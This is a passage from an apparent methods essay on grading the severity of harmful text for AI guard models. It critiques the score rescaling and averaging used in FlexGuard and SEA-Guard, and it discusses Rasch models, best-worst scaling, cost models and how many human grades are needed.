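In FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues took a more direct approach by asking a language model to score texts in two public datasets from 0 to 100, using a rubric with five 20-point tiers. To choose the model, they tested three on 1,000 texts that people had also graded, and picked Doubao-1.6-Pro because it agreed with people most often.

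The model's scores sometimes conflicted with the existing safe/unsafe labels. To correct this, Ding and colleagues squeezed the scores of safe texts into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe texts into the range from 40 to 100. If *r′* is the original score, the new score is

$$r=\begin{cases}0.4\,r' & \text{if the label is safe}\\ 40+0.6\,r' & \text{if the label is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

The table shows what this does to a score from each tier.

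| Original score | New score if labelled safe | New score if labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (benign) | 4 (benign) | 46 (moderate) |
| 30 (low) | 12 (benign) | 58 (moderate) |
| 55 (moderate) | 22 (low) | 73 (high) |
| 70 (high) | 28 (low) | 82 (extreme) |
| 90 (extreme) | 36 (low) | 94 (extreme) |

The adjustment raised the model's agreement with people from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for answers. The other two language models also improved on both tasks, by 2.3 to 4 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but small. It may be small because the formula also moves scores that were already consistent with the label. For example, if the model gave a high score to a text that annotators called unsafe, the formula makes that score extreme. Moving only the scores that were on the wrong side of 40 for their label would avoid this.

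A wrong label does more damage. No text labelled safe can score above 40. If annotators mistakenly marked instructions for poisoning someone as safe, a correct score of 90 would become 36, and FlexGuard would learn to treat such instructions as low-severity. A harmless text mislabelled as unsafe would score at least 40.

Such errors may be fairly common among difficult texts. When Ferrao and colleagues had students relabel difficult requests from WildGuardMix, one of the two training datasets, about 15% changed from safe to harmful. The adjustment helps if the label is right more often than the language model when the two disagree. When they disagree sharply, such as when a text labeled "safe" has a score of 90, a developer would do better to have a person review the text.

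Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, use a language model to grade texts for a guard model that covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The model judges each text ten times, reasoning afresh each time, and chooses one of five levels. The researchers assign the levels equally spaced values:

| Level | Value |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0 |
| Safe–sensitive | 0.25 |
| Sensitive | 0.5 |
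| Sensitive–harmful | 0.75 |
| Harmful | 1 |

The text's score is the average of the ten values. A text that scores below 0.33 counts as safe, one above 0.66 as harmful, and anything in between as sensitive.

Suppose six verdicts are "sensitive" and four are "harmful". The score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, so the text is classed as harmful. If "sensitive" were worth 0.3 instead, the score would be 0.58 and the text would be classed as sensitive. The five levels are ordinal, so the verdicts don't determine which value is right. *SafeAtlas-VL* also assumes values for its levels when it converts its five levels into a score from 0 to 100.

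Averaging also fails to distinguish uncertainty about whether a text is harmful from moderate severity. Ten "sensitive" ratings give a score of 0.5, and so do five "safe" and five "harmful" ratings. A mildly offensive text would therefore get the same score as one that is either innocent or dangerous.

### Severity or just the rubric?

The best check of rubric scores comes from Ding and colleagues, who had people grade 1,000 texts from scratch. The rank correlation between the language model's scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for answers.

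These rank correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If the five tiers were equally common, a score that only separated the two lowest from the three highest would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the tiers, even though it wouldn't distinguish moderate harm from extreme harm. The percentage of exact matches is better evidence. Such a score could match the human tier at most 40% of the time, well below the language model's 69.9% and 63.2% before the adjustment. So the model does distinguish degrees of harm in much the same way as people who used the five tiers.

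Whether those tiers measure severity depends on the rubric. It rates violent requests from 0 to 4. A user who expresses an intent to harm but mentions no method gets level 2, and one who asks for a complete guide gets level 4. A man who announces that he will kill his family tonight fits level 2. The rubric also adds points if the harmful theme takes up much of the text and subtracts points for vague wording. A level 3 request gets 70 points, and bonuses of 8, 3 and 3 can raise it to 84, which moves it from the high tier to the extreme one. The proportion of harmful text and the clarity of the wording may help predict whether a request breaks a rule, but a short or veiled request can be just as dangerous.

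FlexGuard's results have a related weakness. Ding and colleagues built their benchmark by having a language model suggest severity tiers and people correct them, using the same kind of rubric that FlexGuard learned from. FlexGuard therefore learned the benchmark's definition of severity and the other guard models did not, which may explain some of its lead.

Even with the same rubric, the choice of language model can change the severity scores considerably. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 agreed with people on 51.8% of prompts, compared with 69.9% for Doubao.

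In a stronger test, people who have never seen the rubric would read pairs of harmful texts from the same category and choose the worse text in each pair. If the scores predicted these choices as well as they predict the tiers, that would be good evidence that the scores measure severity beyond the rubric.

### Going back to people

Annotators can provide information about degree without rating severity directly. In hate speech research by Chris Kennedy and colleagues, on which Sachdeva and Boudol build, they answer a series of narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it is insulting, whether it dehumanises a group and whether it calls for violence. A faceted version of the Rasch model combines the answers. In its simplest yes-or-no form, it is

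$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\theta-\delta-\alpha$$

where θ is the comment's position on the scale, δ is how extreme a comment must be before people say yes to the question, and α is how reluctant the annotator is to say yes.

Take two invented comments with θ values of 1 and 3, and an average annotator with an α of 0:

| Question | δ | Chance of yes, θ = 1 | Chance of yes, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
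| Is it insulting? | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| Does it dehumanise a group? | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Does it call for violence? | 3 | 12% | 50% |

The question about violence separates the comments clearly, while the one about insults barely does. Because the questions have different cut-offs, their answers together distinguish comments over a wider range of severity than a single safe/unsafe label can. The model also estimates how strict or lenient each annotator is (α), so a comment doesn't look milder just because its annotators were lenient.

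This approach requires several answers per comment, and it assumes that all the questions measure the same thing. A politely worded proposal to expel a minority may contain no insult, yet be worse than a string of slurs. If many texts violate the assumption like this, a single number describes them badly. The questions also determine what the scale measures, so a scale built from questions about hate speech won't rank weapon instructions.

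Comparisons leave more of the judgment to the annotator. The Reddit comments in Ruddit, one of the datasets used in Jigsaw's competition, were graded by best–worst scaling. Annotators see four comments and choose the most and the least offensive. If they choose A as the most offensive and D as the least, A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices rank five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

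A comment's score is the share of times people chose it as most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as least offensive. If a comment appears in eight sets, and people choose it as most offensive five times and least offensive once, its score is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

The method avoids the problem of personal cut-offs, since a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which comment is worst. But each score depends on the other comments in the collection. A comment that people always choose as most offensive scores 1, no matter how much worse it is than the others, and its score could fall if researchers added worse comments. The scores also don't show where the line between safe and unsafe falls.

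Binary labels can supply that missing line. Annotators for *PKU-SafeRLHF* compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the safer one. The researchers combined 166,800 such preference records with safe/unsafe labels to train a "cost model", which gives each answer a number *C*. The standard formula for learning from comparisons is

$$P(A\text{ is more harmful than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_A-C_B)}}$$

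The comparisons push *C* up for the more harmful of two answers. The labels push it above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

The researchers then asked people to grade answers for safety. The cost model's scores followed these grades, and its zero point fell between the grades for safe and unsafe answers, although the model had not been trained on any grades. This suggests that comparisons and binary labels complement each other. However, annotators compared only answers to the same question. Nobody compared bribery advice with an insult, for example, so how *C* ranks the two depends on how well the model generalises.

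### Human grades

Grades avoid this gap because each one refers to the same written scale, whatever the question. *PKU-SafeRLHF* contains 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels:

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect, within the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
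| Severe | Serious, widespread harm to groups | National or international resources |

These definitions give great weight to the number of victims. A single murder counts as moderate harm because severe harm has to affect a group. The definitions can also be applied inconsistently. One example in the guidelines advises a pupil to beat up a classmate with an iron rod until he gives in. This is graded as minor harm because it is unlikely to kill the classmate, although minor harm is meant to be legal.

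GPT-4 suggested labels with an analysis, and the human annotators then made their own decisions. Agreement ranged from 83.8% to 88.2% between the human groups, from crowdworkers to researchers, and from 82.3% to 86.2% between GPT-4 and these groups. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures cover severity, the safety label or both. Agreement was also probably higher than it would have been with independent judgments, because annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions and the team sent back batches that failed quality checks.

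Even with a dataset this large, severity was harder to predict than whether content was safe. A classifier trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.93 for telling safe from unsafe, but only 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. It missed 36% of the severe cases. Minor harm may be hardest because it borders on both safe and moderate content.

Human grades are still the most useful addition for a company with a graded policy, because they can match the tiers it enforces. They are also the most expensive, so the company has to work out how many it needs.

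### How few grades would be enough?

A developer who already has a score for each text can use a small graded sample to learn what severity the scores correspond to. For example, Ding and colleagues used a validation set of about 400 items to choose FlexGuard's cut-offs for each setting. On answers under the loose setting, F1 rose from 77.0 with the rubric's original cut-offs to 82.4 with the new ones. It barely changed under the other two settings.

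One hundred randomly chosen unsafe texts per category would be a reasonable starting point for a dataset like BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. If three people graded each text, that would take 4,200 grades, about 1.3% of the number of annotations BeaverTails already has. If the true rank correlation between scores and grades were 0.6, an estimate from 100 texts would usually fall between 0.45 and 0.71. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful score from a nearly useless one, but not to choose between two good ones.

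The sample can also correct estimates for the whole dataset. Let *g* be a model's estimate of the probability that people would grade a text as severe, and let *s* be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The share of severe texts is then approximately

$$\text{average of } g \text{ over all texts}+\text{average of }(s-g)\text{ over the graded texts}$$

The second term corrects the model's average error, so the estimate is sound even if the model is biased. If the correlation between *g* and *s* is 0.6 and the model's estimates are on the right scale, the developer needs 36% fewer grades than without the model. The method requires a random sample, or one where the developer knows each text's chance of selection and corrects for it. It improves the estimate of the total but not the score of any particular text.

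Three graders may be too few. If *r* is the reliability of one person's grades, the reliability of the average of *k* people is

$$R=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Krippendorff's alpha can serve as a rough value for *r*. *BingoGuard* reports an alpha of 0.67, at which two people per text are enough for a reliability of 0.8. At the 0.19 for cyberbullying severity in Bisharat and colleagues' data, 17 people per text would be needed. Making the rubric clearer could therefore save more money than using a smaller sample.

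All of this assumes that the existing scores put texts roughly in order of severity. Grades can show that texts scoring 0.9 are mostly moderate, but if a threat to slap someone and a threat to shoot someone both score 0.9, rescaling the scores cannot separate them. The relation between scores and grades must also hold for ungraded texts. It may differ between categories, which is why the example samples each one separately, and it may change when users find new ways to phrase a request.

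If the scores don't already rank harms by severity, a model has to learn the ranking from graded examples, and it usually needs more of them. BingoGuard learned to assign severity levels from 2,600 graded answers along with binary labels. A system with few adjustable weights might need fewer grades. SafetyAnalyst has only 28 weights, and fitting them to 500 graded prompts instead of 500 yes-or-no labels could show how much more a major effect should count than a significant one.

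The most severe texts are the hardest to cover because they are rare. If 2% of unsafe texts are severe, a random sample of 1,400 contains only about 28 of them, or two per category. A developer can find more by grading mainly texts with high scores. Suppose the top tenth of the scores contains 80% of the severe texts. About 16% of the texts in that tenth are then severe, so grading 625 of them would find about 100 severe texts, while a random sample would need 5,000 to find as many. But the other 20% of the severe texts are spread among the lower scores, where grading another 625 would find only about three. That is too few to show what the severe texts with low scores have in common.
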